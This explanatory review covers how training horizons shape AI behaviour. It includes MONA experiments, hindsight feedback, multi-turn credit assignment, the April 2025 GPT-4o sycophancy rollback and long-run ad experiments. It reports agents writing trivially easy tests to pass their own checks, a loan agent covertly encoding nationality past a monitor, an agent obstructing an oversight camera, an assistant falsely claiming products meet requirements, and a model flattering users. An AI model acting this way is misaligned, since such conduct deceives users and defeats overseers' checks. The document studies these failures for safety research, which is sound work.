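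Context swapping had no significant effect on these changes when combined with population-based training, and it made learning harder when used alone. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the environment become different over time, so good recommendations in one are bad in another. The dilemma avoids this problem because its rules never change and no choice has an effect beyond the next step.

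### Adding an overseer's approval

An agent that optimises only present reward is of little use for tasks that need preparation. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to get agents to prepare while keeping the optimisation short-sighted. An overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be later, and the agent receives this judgement immediately as part of its reward.

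In each state s, MONA chooses

π(s) = argmax over a of [rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)],

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. In the Harvard game, an overseer who understood the rules could give each maximising press an approval of 2/3, the amount it adds to later payments. The maximising button would then be better by 1/3 on the present step alone. An overseer who didn't understand the rules might give no approval, and the agent would learn to meliorate.

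With policy gradients, Farquhar and colleagues implement myopic optimisation by cutting each recorded attempt into one-step episodes before the update. Short episodes caused an error in the Harvard game, but here they stop the agent from learning to set up later rewards that it should not have. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that the designer would not want, at least two of which are necessary for the strategy to work. The overseer does not need to recognise the strategy and only needs to approve of the preparatory step less than a better alternative.

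The paper proves a limited version of this claim. In its causal model, an agent under MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards when choosing its present action, whereas an ordinary agent does. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives for that action.

### Comparisons with ordinary reinforcement learning

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, using the same rewards for both. Only the horizon differed.

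In the coding environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model rated whether the tests were correct, and the reward for the code was mainly the fraction of the agent's own tests that the code passed. The researchers trained on 649 problems and evaluated on 500 others, with ten runs per method. They told the agent to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training.

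Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but very easy tests, which let it pass with code that did not solve the problem. This was obvious after about 500 training steps. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA agent, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. MONA's one-step training did not reward the agent for making the second step easier, and the agent's programming improved throughout training.

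The loan environment also had two steps. The agent summarised a loan application, then used only the summary to decide whether to accept it. The designers wanted the agent to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. But they built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that used only the finances could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

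Over five runs per method, MONA reached roughly this limit and ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it. To check why, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, which shows that it had found an indirect way to pass nationality through the summary. The MONA agent's score hardly changed. The monitor almost never penalised either agent.

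The monitor may not have caused this concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, yet the ordinary agent still conveyed it only indirectly. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point, and a camera is supposed to end the attempt after one box, but the agent can earn more by obstructing the camera first. Here the overseer's approval for an action was the reward that a policy completing the task as intended would go on to earn from the new position. Obstructing the camera does not help a policy that will push only one box, so that action earned no extra approval.

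Farquhar and colleagues used value iteration, which calculates the best choice looking a fixed number of steps ahead, and varied that number (the horizon) from 1 to 50. With a horizon of one step, the agent did what the designers wanted. As the horizon grew, it tampered with the camera from more and more starting positions. When random errors made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but a range of horizons still worked. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, put that range at something like 5 to 15 steps.

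*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for the version trained with PPO. Ordinary PPO ended with tampering in 91.5% of attempts and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% for MONA. These figures come from result files that the original team released, so they confirm what its runs produced but are not a new replication.

A method might reduce tampering only by making an agent less likely to discover it. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always tampered. The agent unlearned tampering in about as many steps as it normally took to learn the task from scratch, so the change in incentives must have mattered.

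A further experiment was inconclusive. Two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this, but ended up bidding competitively under both ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA. Because ordinary reinforcement learning did not produce the unwanted strategy, the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents it. The team blames the training set-up, which had long episodes and two agents learning at once.

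### What the restriction costs

Ordinary reinforcement learning will usually earn more measured reward than MONA, because that is what it optimises. How much less MONA earns depends on the approval. If the approval exactly equals the future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the future reward under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert and may do better. Both results assume perfect optimisation.

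Agents trained only on present reward would probably miss good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37" from the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Filan, who knows the game well, was less sure. People can often recognise a good idea they would not have had themselves, and Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they had seen it.

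To measure how much performance myopic training sacrifices, Filan suggested training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement as the approval signal and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea. The published environments provide little evidence about this loss, because their measured rewards were deliberately faulty and MONA did better on what the designers wanted. They also required little foresight. In the loan task, nothing rewarded the agent for including useful information in its summary, but the applications were short enough that it could repeat nearly everything. Lindner expected worse results with long applications and a limit on the summary's length.

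A designer can compromise by letting the agent optimise over a few steps. A longer horizon generally makes the agent more capable and gives it more room for unwanted strategies. But looking slightly further ahead can lead to a worse choice, as in the earlier example of an action whose effects change sign from step to step. Because of such cases, Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a short horizon rules out any particular class of strategy. An agent may also take a strategy's preparatory step for an unrelated reason and then exploit the result.

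In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most unwanted behaviour. They intended it for more capable systems, or for cases where even a low rate of concealed failures would be unacceptable.

### Unwanted behaviour within one step

MONA does not prevent bad actions that earn a high reward immediately. For example, a chatbot can get a good rating for a single response by flattering its user. In the second step of the coding environment, the agent sometimes wrote code tailored to its tests, and the researchers added a separate penalty for long code to discourage this.

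The loan task has a similar gap. In the second step, the agent is rewarded for using any trace of nationality remaining in the summary, even if it left the trace unintentionally. Lindner thought that stronger training might teach it to use such traces.

How much MONA can prevent depends on the length of each step. If a step is one click, the overseer has little to check, but the agent can discover very little for itself. A step as long as a day's work may contain a whole unwanted plan, and it requires a better overseer because there is more to judge. Lindner advised using the longest step in which the model could not cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people could not reverse.

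### How much depends on the overseer

Filan questioned why MONA worked in the coding environment. If the first step earned reward only for correct tests, MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer thorough tests to easy ones. Lindner replied that the language model rating the tests probably also scored thorough ones higher, although its instructions covered only validity and correctness. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The same rater failed to prevent the problem under ordinary reinforcement learning, so the shorter horizon clearly mattered, but the good tests may also have depended on the rater's higher scores for thoroughness or on the agent's initial habits.

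In 2020, Richard Ngo raised the more general objection that an overseer who imagines the future can get it wrong. Suppose the overseer correctly predicts that a plan will produce impressive results but doesn't foresee that its means will be unacceptable. The overseer then approves the first step, and the agent learns the plan even though it optimises only for the present. This failure requires partial foresight, because an overseer who foresaw neither the results nor the means would have no reason to approve, and one who foresaw both would refuse. Lindner agreed that the failure could happen but thought partial foresight was less likely than either of the other cases.

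Farquhar and colleagues produced a similar failure in the loan environment. They gave the summary to a fixed copy of the model, let that copy make the decision, and used the resulting reward as approval, instead of asking a rater to judge the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries that led the copy to take nationality into account. It still optimised over only one step, but the approval for that step now depended on the outcome.

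The researchers advise basing approval on what the overseer can predict and understand. Basing it on how the overseer would finish the task is among the safest choices, but it also limits the agent most. A prediction market might allow better strategies, but traders could foresee a high reward without caring how the agent would get it. At the other extreme, an overseer could wait to base approval on the real outcome, which would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

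The experiments with inaccurate approval tested only random errors, which Lindner called fairly benign. Such errors are unlikely to favour every step of a complicated unwanted plan. A consistent bias towards those steps would be more dangerous, and its effect is still unknown.

Heath tried replacing the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated the probabilities of intended behaviour and tampering, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never tampered but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to tamper, so this result does not show that the learned approval prevented tampering.

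## Language models trained by reinforcement

MONA deliberately shortens the training horizon, but in most language model training the horizon depends on where the developer can get a score. If people rate one reply at a time, the episode ends with the reply, whereas it can cover a whole job if a program can check that an agent has finished the job. In both cases, training usually optimises reward through the end of the episode.

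### Within a single answer

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe this process in the usual reinforcement learning framework. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, each token is an action, and the episode is one complete response. The reward is typically 0 until the response ends, when the whole response receives a score. The score can be based, for example, on whether a maths answer is correct or on the output of a reward model, a network trained to predict people's preferences. The discount factor is commonly 1.

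In this arrangement, early tokens earn no reward of their own that could lead the learner away from a better answer. With a discount factor of 0, the learner would get a signal only for its final token. With a factor of 1, a tedious check near the start of a proof gets as much credit as the line that states the result, so training makes the check more likely if answers that include it are correct more often. This is REINFORCE with an eligibility trace as long as the answer, and it has the usual noise in its gradient estimates.

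Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the discount is left out for language models because every answer ends. Some implementations still use a factor slightly below 1 when they calculate advantages, to reduce variance on long sequences.

The weighting factor λ, which controls how far training relies on value estimates, can also cut early tokens off from the final reward. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) examines this in models that write long chains of reasoning before answering. When λ is below 1, the final reward's contribution to the value estimate for an earlier token is multiplied by λ for every token in between. At λ = 0.95, only 0.6% is left 100 tokens before the end, and practically nothing 1,000 tokens before the end. The paper favours λ = 1 for training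 the value estimates, which removes the decay.

A few developers discount rewards deliberately. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a factor below 1 so that models reason in fewer tokens. With a factor of 0.9995, for example, a reward of 1 for a correct answer shrinks to 0.61 if the answer takes 1,000 tokens and to 0.14 if it takes 4,000. The same penalty on length made Ma and colleagues' agents fail some of their harder tasks, but here shorter answers are the goal.

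### When each reply is its own episode

The horizon is much shorter in conversations. In standard preference collection, an annotator reads the conversation so far and ranks several candidates for the next reply, so whatever the user says afterwards is outside the episode. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models tend to guess what an ambiguous request means. An annotator who sees only one reply may well prefer a complete answer that assumes too much to a clarifying question.

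One example from Zhang and colleagues uses the word "football". Suppose 60% of the users who ask about a football record mean soccer and 40% mean the American game. The model can answer for soccer or ask which sport the user means. If it asks, it gives the right answer in the next turn 95% of the time, but the extra exchange reduces the value to the user by 0.10 of a correct answer. Users who get an answer about the wrong sport don't notice. The annotator's ratings in the table are invented, but they follow the pattern that Zhang and colleagues suspect.

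| First reply | Annotator's rating of this reply | Correct answers by the end of this reply | Value after the next exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident guess | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Clarifying question | 0.50 | 0 | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 |

Training on the first or second column teaches the model to guess, and training on the third teaches it to ask. The second and third columns both measure whether the user gets a correct answer and differ only in when the measurement ends, so the error in the second column is purely one of horizon. The annotator's rating is also inflated, because the annotator gives a guess 0.80 when it is right only 60% of the time. Extending the episode would not correct this, because an annotator who is impressed by confidence would still be impressed at the end of a longer conversation.

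Short episodes don't have to produce short-sighted replies. An annotator who accurately predicted the rest of the conversation would rate the question 0.85 and the guess 0.60, and training on that single reply would teach the model to ask. The annotator would then have the same role as MONA's overseer.

Guessing can also be better than asking. If users always noticed a wrong guess, and then got what they wanted as reliably as after a clarifying question, guessing would be worth 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.94. This is more than asking would be worth, because only users who got a wrong guess would need an extra exchange.

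Even a reward calculated over a whole conversation leaves out later outcomes unless somebody predicts them. For example, a student may get a finished essay from a chatbot, rate it highly, and fail an exam on the same subject a month later.

### Rewards that count later turns

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model learns to ask better questions when each question is judged by the exchange that follows it. They started with models that had learned to ask clarifying questions by imitating examples written by GPT-4. For each ambiguous query, the model produced six candidate questions, which the researchers ranked in different ways. One ranking came from a reward model trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies. Another came from simulated users, who answered each question and then checked whether the model's next answer was the one they wanted. The researchers then trained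 the models on the rankings with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model.

The test set contained 1,960 queries, 1,172 of them ambiguous. Scores are F1 out of 100, which falls when the model gives wrong answers or misses right ones.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly, never asks | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
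| Asks, after imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, ranked by single-reply preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks, ranked by the answer that follows | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking by the later answer beat the single-reply ranking by 4.4 to 5.6 points for all three models. Some of the gain may come from a more accurate reward rather than the longer horizon, because the simulated users had access to the correct answers, whereas the single-reply ranking used a general reward model trained to predict preferences on other tasks.

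The last three rows also compare models that always ask. In a separate test, a Llama 2 model could choose whether to ask or answer, and training on the later outcome raised its score from 21.3 to 24.3. The trained model asked on 56% of queries. Asking on a random 56% would have scored 23.4, so most of the improvement came from asking more often, not from choosing when to ask.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of horizon more cleanly. Its method simulates how the conversation might continue after a reply, and the reply's reward is the average score of the simulated conversations. A second language model plays the user and reveals its goal gradually. The score is the sum of task success, a penalty for the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and another language model's rating of how engaging the conversation is. A window, w, limits how many further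 turns the simulation covers.

With w = 0, the same score applies to the reply alone. Wu and colleagues compared this with windows of one, two and three turns on a task where the model helps a user write a document. Longer windows generally gave documents closer to the intended one, with less text and more engagement. The score had the same components throughout, so the shorter horizon must account for the weaker results at w = 0. Wu and colleagues preferred a window of two turns as a compromise between the benefit of simulation and the computation it requires.

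One of their coding examples resembles the football case. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model writes one immediately and, without asking, converts everything to lower case and removes common words such as "the". The simulated user objects, but the corrected version still fails. The trained model first asks about these choices, and its final code passes every test. A language model that rated the two opening replies for helpfulness scored the original model's guess higher than the trained model's question. Both replies scored 0 on task success alone, since the guess was wrong and the question contained no code. The reward from simulated turns was clearly higher for the question, especially with windows of two and three turns.

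The full method improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on all three tasks that Wu and colleagues built. The original model solved 11.0% of difficult maths problems. Telling it to ask questions raised this to 12.5%, and training it on simulated conversations with DPO raised it to 16.5%. On coding problems, the corresponding figures were 9.3%, 11.0% and 13.0%. The engagement rating on the document task rose much more, from 46 to 92 out of 100, but this is less informative because the rating was part of the reward.

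The trained model still asked for clarification when given questions about short passages, a task it had not trained on. It did so for 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. It also asked more unnecessary questions, and answered only 72% of the unambiguous questions directly, compared with 90% for the original model.

In a study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the assistants over at least eight turns. Those who used the trained model reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and finished 10.4% sooner than those who used the original. This is good evidence that the training helped real users. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the horizon, because the study did not include a model trained with the same score and a window of zero.

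### Feedback before and after the consequences

An assistant can score well at the end of a conversation by making its user expect too much. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with a shopping assistant in *RLHS*. In each conversation, a customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and can buy one of three products or nothing. Only the assistant can see the specifications, so the customer has to ask about them.

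A larger language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. In one condition, it gave its preference right after deciding what to buy. In the other, it was first told whether the product had the feature the customer needed. Liang and colleagues call the second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, because a model generates the outcome and no real purchase is needed. Each condition supplied 10,000 training comparisons.

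They measured two results on scales that run from −1 to 1. One was the customer's immediate satisfaction. The other was the customer's true utility:

- 0 for buying nothing;
- −1 for buying a product without the required feature;
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

When a Llama 2 model was trained on immediate feedback with PPO, satisfaction was 0.97 and utility was −0.71. An average that low is possible only if at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. The assistant had learned to claim that products met requirements when they did not. Training with hindsight instead gave lower satisfaction, at 0.41, but raised utility to 0.18. With DPO, immediate feedback also led to negative utility, though less extreme, at −0.51.

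Liang and colleagues then tested two DPO-trained assistants on 200 people, both based on Llama 3. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after deciding, and again after buyers had learned whether the product was suitable. Buyers could then return it.

| Assistant's training | Rating after deciding | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
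| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either assistant.

The theoretical part of the paper treats ordinary feedback as hindsight with a horizon of zero. If the evaluator instead sees the first N steps of what follows, the most that the comparison between two policies can be wrong by, because of the missing later steps, is

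γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50.

However, the experiments changed what evaluators knew as well as when they gave feedback. A customer who could read the specifications during the conversation would have caught a false claim immediately. So the assistant was exploiting ignorance at least as much as delay, and immediate satisfaction was a reward that measured the wrong thing. In one version, evaluators got full information about the outcome before giving feedback, but the customer still had to decide without seeing the specifications. Liang and colleagues did not test letting customers read the specifications before deciding, which would have separated the effect of ignorance from that of delay.

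Their own explanation also relies on what evaluators know. Before the outcome, an evaluator has to predict it, and the assistant's claims influence that prediction. The claims can't influence a simulated outcome if the simulator never sees them. The simulation can even be fairly inaccurate. When the small Llama 2 model simulated the outcomes itself, PPO training still gave a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the simulator ten times its size.

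Hindsight feedback takes the opposite approach to MONA, in which the overseer judges an action before its outcome is known. Hindsight feedback stops the assistant from gaining reward by making false promises, but it also rewards the assistant for influencing what its users do next. This was harmless in the shopping task because the customer's requirement was fixed and the assistant could not change it.

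### Credit across the turns of a long task

When a model works as an agent, searching the web or running code over many turns, developers often extend the episode to cover the whole task. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the basic setup, in which the agent gets a single reward at the end of the interaction and training aims to maximise the expected value of that reward. The benefit of an early search therefore counts towards this objective even if it comes 20 turns later.

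Working out which turns mattered remains difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) notes that using a single score for the whole attempt is simple and robust, but can be slow to credit important early steps. Finer-grained credit helps most in long tasks, as the results for the simulated household agents showed, and much of the work since 2025 assigns credit turn by turn.

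Treating a turn, rather than a token, as one action makes the problem much shorter. A task of 20 turns with 500 tokens each has 20 actions instead of 10,000. Seen from the first turn, a discount factor of 0.99 per token shrinks the final reward to essentially nothing, while 0.99 per turn leaves 83% of it. The same discount factor can therefore make a learner extremely short-sighted or fairly patient, depending on what counts as a step.

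*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) sets up the problem this way and compares different ways of attaching rewards to turns. *VETTA* (2026) learns values for both turns and tokens. It first estimates how much a turn contributed, then raises or lowers the credit of individual tokens to reflect which parts of the reply mattered, keeping the turn's average credit unchanged. VETTA improved its agents' performance. The final reward was already inside the horizon, so the improvement probably came from assigning credit more accurately.

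Other methods add new information about each turn. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, SWEET-RL trains with a critic that has access to information hidden from the agent, while TARL uses a language model to judge every turn. The survey of deep research systems describes MT-GRPO, which rewards early turns by combining part of the final result with each turn's own score, such as the quality of a search.

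Scoring individual turns can make an agent short-sighted again. Suppose one search query has a turn score of 0.9 and leads to success half the time, while another scores 0.6 and leads to success 70% of the time. Training favours the second query if it uses only the final result, and the first if it uses only the turn score. If the total reward is the final result (1 for success, 0 for failure) plus the turn score multiplied by a weight, the first query wins whenever the weight is above 2/3, because its 0.3 advantage in turn score then adds more than the 0.2 it loses in success. This happens even though the horizon covers the whole task, because the added score rewards searches that merely look good.

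### How trained models choose

A training method's horizon determines which consequences it can reinforce, but not how far ahead the resulting model can plan. A model trained on separate ratings of each reply may still write a sensible 20-year savings plan, because its training text included many such plans and annotators liked the reply that contained one. Conversely, a model trained on whole tasks can still make greedy choices in a new task.

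In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested three versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on bandit tasks. In these tasks, each of several buttons gives rewards with a fixed average that the player doesn't know. Each model made 50 choices, with a record of its earlier choices and rewards in its context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time.

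With ten buttons, the two larger models tried only 65% of them on average and the smallest tried 40%, even when they reasoned in writing before choosing. They mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten steps and kept pressing the best one they had found. If the buttons they try are no better than the rest, the larger models leave the best button untried about a third of the time.

When one choice appeared many times in the record, the smallest model repeated it 96% of the time regardless of the reward, while the largest model did so only 14% of the time.

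A language model can choose greedily even after working out what a better method recommends. Schmied and colleagues prompted the largest model to apply a standard rule that gives a bonus to buttons it has rarely tried. The model correctly identified the button the rule recommended 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose that button only 21% of the time and the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time. Similarly, some players in the 1993 money-machine experiment could describe the best strategy but did not follow it.

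Reinforcement learning on the same kind of task reduced the problem. Schmied and colleagues credited each choice with all the rewards that came later in the 50-step game, so trying a new button could earn credit through better choices afterwards even if its first result was poor. The share of buttons that the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points. Adding a bonus of 1 for every untried button during training raised the share further, from about 50% to 70%. Schmied and colleagues did not compare their method with training on immediate reward alone, so the experiment does not show how much crediting later rewards contributed.

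These tests measure exploration. A model that never tries the seventh button misses information that would have been useful later, which is short-sighted in one sense. But its choices don't change the reward from any button. The paper's experiments with noughts and crosses come closer to testing delayed consequences, because every move changes the later positions. Training raised the smallest model's average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss. Against a strong search program, the model went from losing almost every game to drawing on average.

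Newer work finds a similar gap between knowledge and choice, although current models are far more capable than Gemma 2, which dates from 2024. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in a simulated world with 46 states, in which a coding agent tries to finish tasks quickly. Versions of Claude read a one-page description and estimated the probabilities of each move's possible results. A planning program used these estimates to find the best move in every state, and its plan took 29.94 minutes per task, the same as a plan based on the true probabilities. When Claude chose the moves directly, tasks took 32.96 minutes (about 10% longer) with quick judgments and 32.21 minutes (about 8% longer) after some reasoning.

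Claude knew enough about the task for the best plan that the planning program could find, so the loss came from how it used that knowledge to choose. The experiment does not show whether its choices were short-sighted or wrong in some other way. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) looks for a related gap in language models between the value information in their internal states and the actions they select.

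*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) identifies short-sighted errors by searching a task's first step for "myopic traps". These are actions that rank near the top when scored on their own but lead to much worse prospects than some alternative, for instance by making the answer unreachable. The method finds traps from the structure of the task before any model attempts it, so it can distinguish a first step into a trap from a random mistake.

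Delayed consequences also cause problems in more realistic simulations. In *RetailBench* (2026), agents managing a shop over a long period often paid attention to a supplier's price but too little to product returns, expiry dates and long-term profit. They also often failed to check the results of their earlier decisions. However, they neglected immediately available information too, so poor attention may explain these failures as much as a short horizon does.

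### Tests that come closest to the Harvard game

No published study appears to have tested a language model on the Harvard game, or tested whether a model's choices meliorate or follow the matching law. The closest test is probably the Iowa Gambling Task, which *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) gave to several models. Players draw cards from four decks. In the standard version, two decks pay $100 a card but lose $1,250 in every ten cards, and the other two pay $50 a card and lose $250 in every ten. The paper describes the models as near-optimal decision-makers that learn differently from people.

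Success at this task doesn't rule out melioration. The attractive decks lose an average of $25 a card and the modest ones gain $25, regardless of the player's earlier choices. A player who moved towards the higher average would end up with the right decks here, but with the wrong button in the Harvard game.

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) compared language models and people on repeated choices with feedback, and checked their choices against simple strategies, such as picking the option with the higher average so far or staying after a win and switching after a loss. Models and people showed similar biases overall but differed greatly in how they reacted from one trial to the next. A language model that pressed the meliorating button as often as a person might therefore be doing so for a different reason.

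Other tests state the delay explicitly. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) asks a model to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), agents can eat now or wait until the last minute for a larger reward. Tasks like these can reveal a preference for early reward, but they can't show whether a model would discover for itself that a choice reduces later reward, which most human players of the Harvard game seem to miss.

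A language model would start the Harvard game with an advantage over those players, because a record of all 800 trials fits easily into a modern context window and would give the model the relevant state. Chance would still hide the effect unless the model tried long runs of each button, and the Gemma 2 results suggest that weaker models might not try them. The test would also need to present the task in an unfamiliar form, because a model that had read the papers on melioration could recognise it and recall the answer.

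Researchers could also study the effect of training by training two copies of a model on the game, one credited only for the present trial and the other for the next ten. By the earlier calculation, the first copy should learn to meliorate and the second to maximise. Testing both copies on a different task with delayed penalties would then show whether a short training horizon produces a lasting habit of short-sighted choice or only a bad strategy for one game.

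## Deployed products that optimise short-term signals

Companies choose between versions of an online product by running A/B tests, which randomly give some users the new version and others the old one, and releasing whichever does better. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from 13 organisations that most such tests last two weeks or less. A company that always releases the winner therefore acts like a learner with a credit horizon of about two weeks, even if it trained each version on a longer horizon.

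### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

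The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that several reward signals score each of the model's replies during training, and that their relative weights shape its behaviour. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not say how much each change contributed.

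OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy and did not reveal the problem. Standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released it. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, so this one partly repeated the measure used to train the update and was very unlikely to expose a fault in it.

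A thumbs-up usually records what someone thinks of a reply soon after reading it, so it can miss later regret, as the early ratings in the shopping-assistant study did. But the fault in GPT-4o showed up quickly. Some testers sensed a problem before release, and within two days of completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was wrong. Better judges of single replies might well have caught the fault without considering long-run effects. A longer horizon might not have been enough, since some people may go on enjoying flattery. OpenAI acknowledged a gap between short-term and long-term results, but it withdrew the update too quickly for anyone to measure the effect on long-run satisfaction.

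### How Google measured learned inattention to ads

Google measured a gap between immediate and long-run return in experiments on its search results page. An extra ad can bring in money today, but if the ad is poor, people also learn to ignore ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) calls this learned inattention "ads blindness" and the opposite change "sightedness".

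Running an ordinary A/B test for several months does not isolate the effect of what users learn, because changing the ads also affects clicks directly. This direct effect varies with the season and with other system updates, and even small variations can hide the learned effect. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added a period after the test in which both groups saw the same ads. Any difference in clicking during that period had to come from what the groups had seen before.

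This design gives no results until the test is over, so Google devised another that tracks users' learning as it happens. One group of browsers, identified by their cookies, gets the new ads every day. A second group gets them for only one day, and Google picks a new second group each day from a large pool that normally gets the old ads. Both groups see the new ads on any given day, so a difference in clicking reflects their past exposure.

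Hohnhold and colleagues plotted the results for ten changes to the number or ranking of ads. Users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at about the same rate each time. An invented example shows how such a curve can mislead a short test. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 10% at once, while users gradually become 15% less willing to click, so that after t days the loss is

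15% × (1 − e^(−t/60)).

On day 14, revenue is still 6.6% higher than before. It drops below its old level after about eight weeks and ends up 6.5% lower.

*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold et al., 2015) found that what Google users learned about ads depended on the quality of the ads they had viewed or clicked, measured by each ad's relevance and the quality of the page it led to. Google had already changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for the long-run effect of showing each ad. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold et al. say was good for both users and the business.

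The long tests only follow browsers that keep their cookies for months, and the people who use them may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain the changes, because ad quality predicted them and larger changes in the ads had larger effects.

### Later experiments on advertising

More recent experiments differ on how much heavy advertising hurts a company in the long run. The music service Pandora varied the number of audio ads for 21 months. According to *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024), listening was about three times as sensitive to ads over that period as a one-month test would have suggested. But more ads also led some listeners to buy a subscription, so the drop in listening overstates Pandora's loss.

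*Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports a 66-day experiment with over five million users of an Android app store. Showing six ads per search instead of one raised revenue per user by 43%. It also lowered total app installs from search by up to 5% and daily engagement by up to 2.2%, and engagement trended downwards among users who saw four or more ads. Searches per user rose by up to 3%, possibly because people had to search more to find what they wanted, so a company that counted searches as a sign of success would have misread the increase.

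The experiment does not show that six ads would lose money in the long run. If revenue is proportional to use, use would have to fall by a further 30% to cancel the gain. An owner who needs cash this year might also knowingly accept a later loss. That owner would be discounting later reward rather than failing to learn, but the two are hard to tell apart from outside the company.

Some of the harm had little to do with the horizon. The store later deployed a rule that set the number of ads for each search phrase using that phrase's recent revenue and installs. The rule earned about as much as always showing five ads and led to about 3% more installs.

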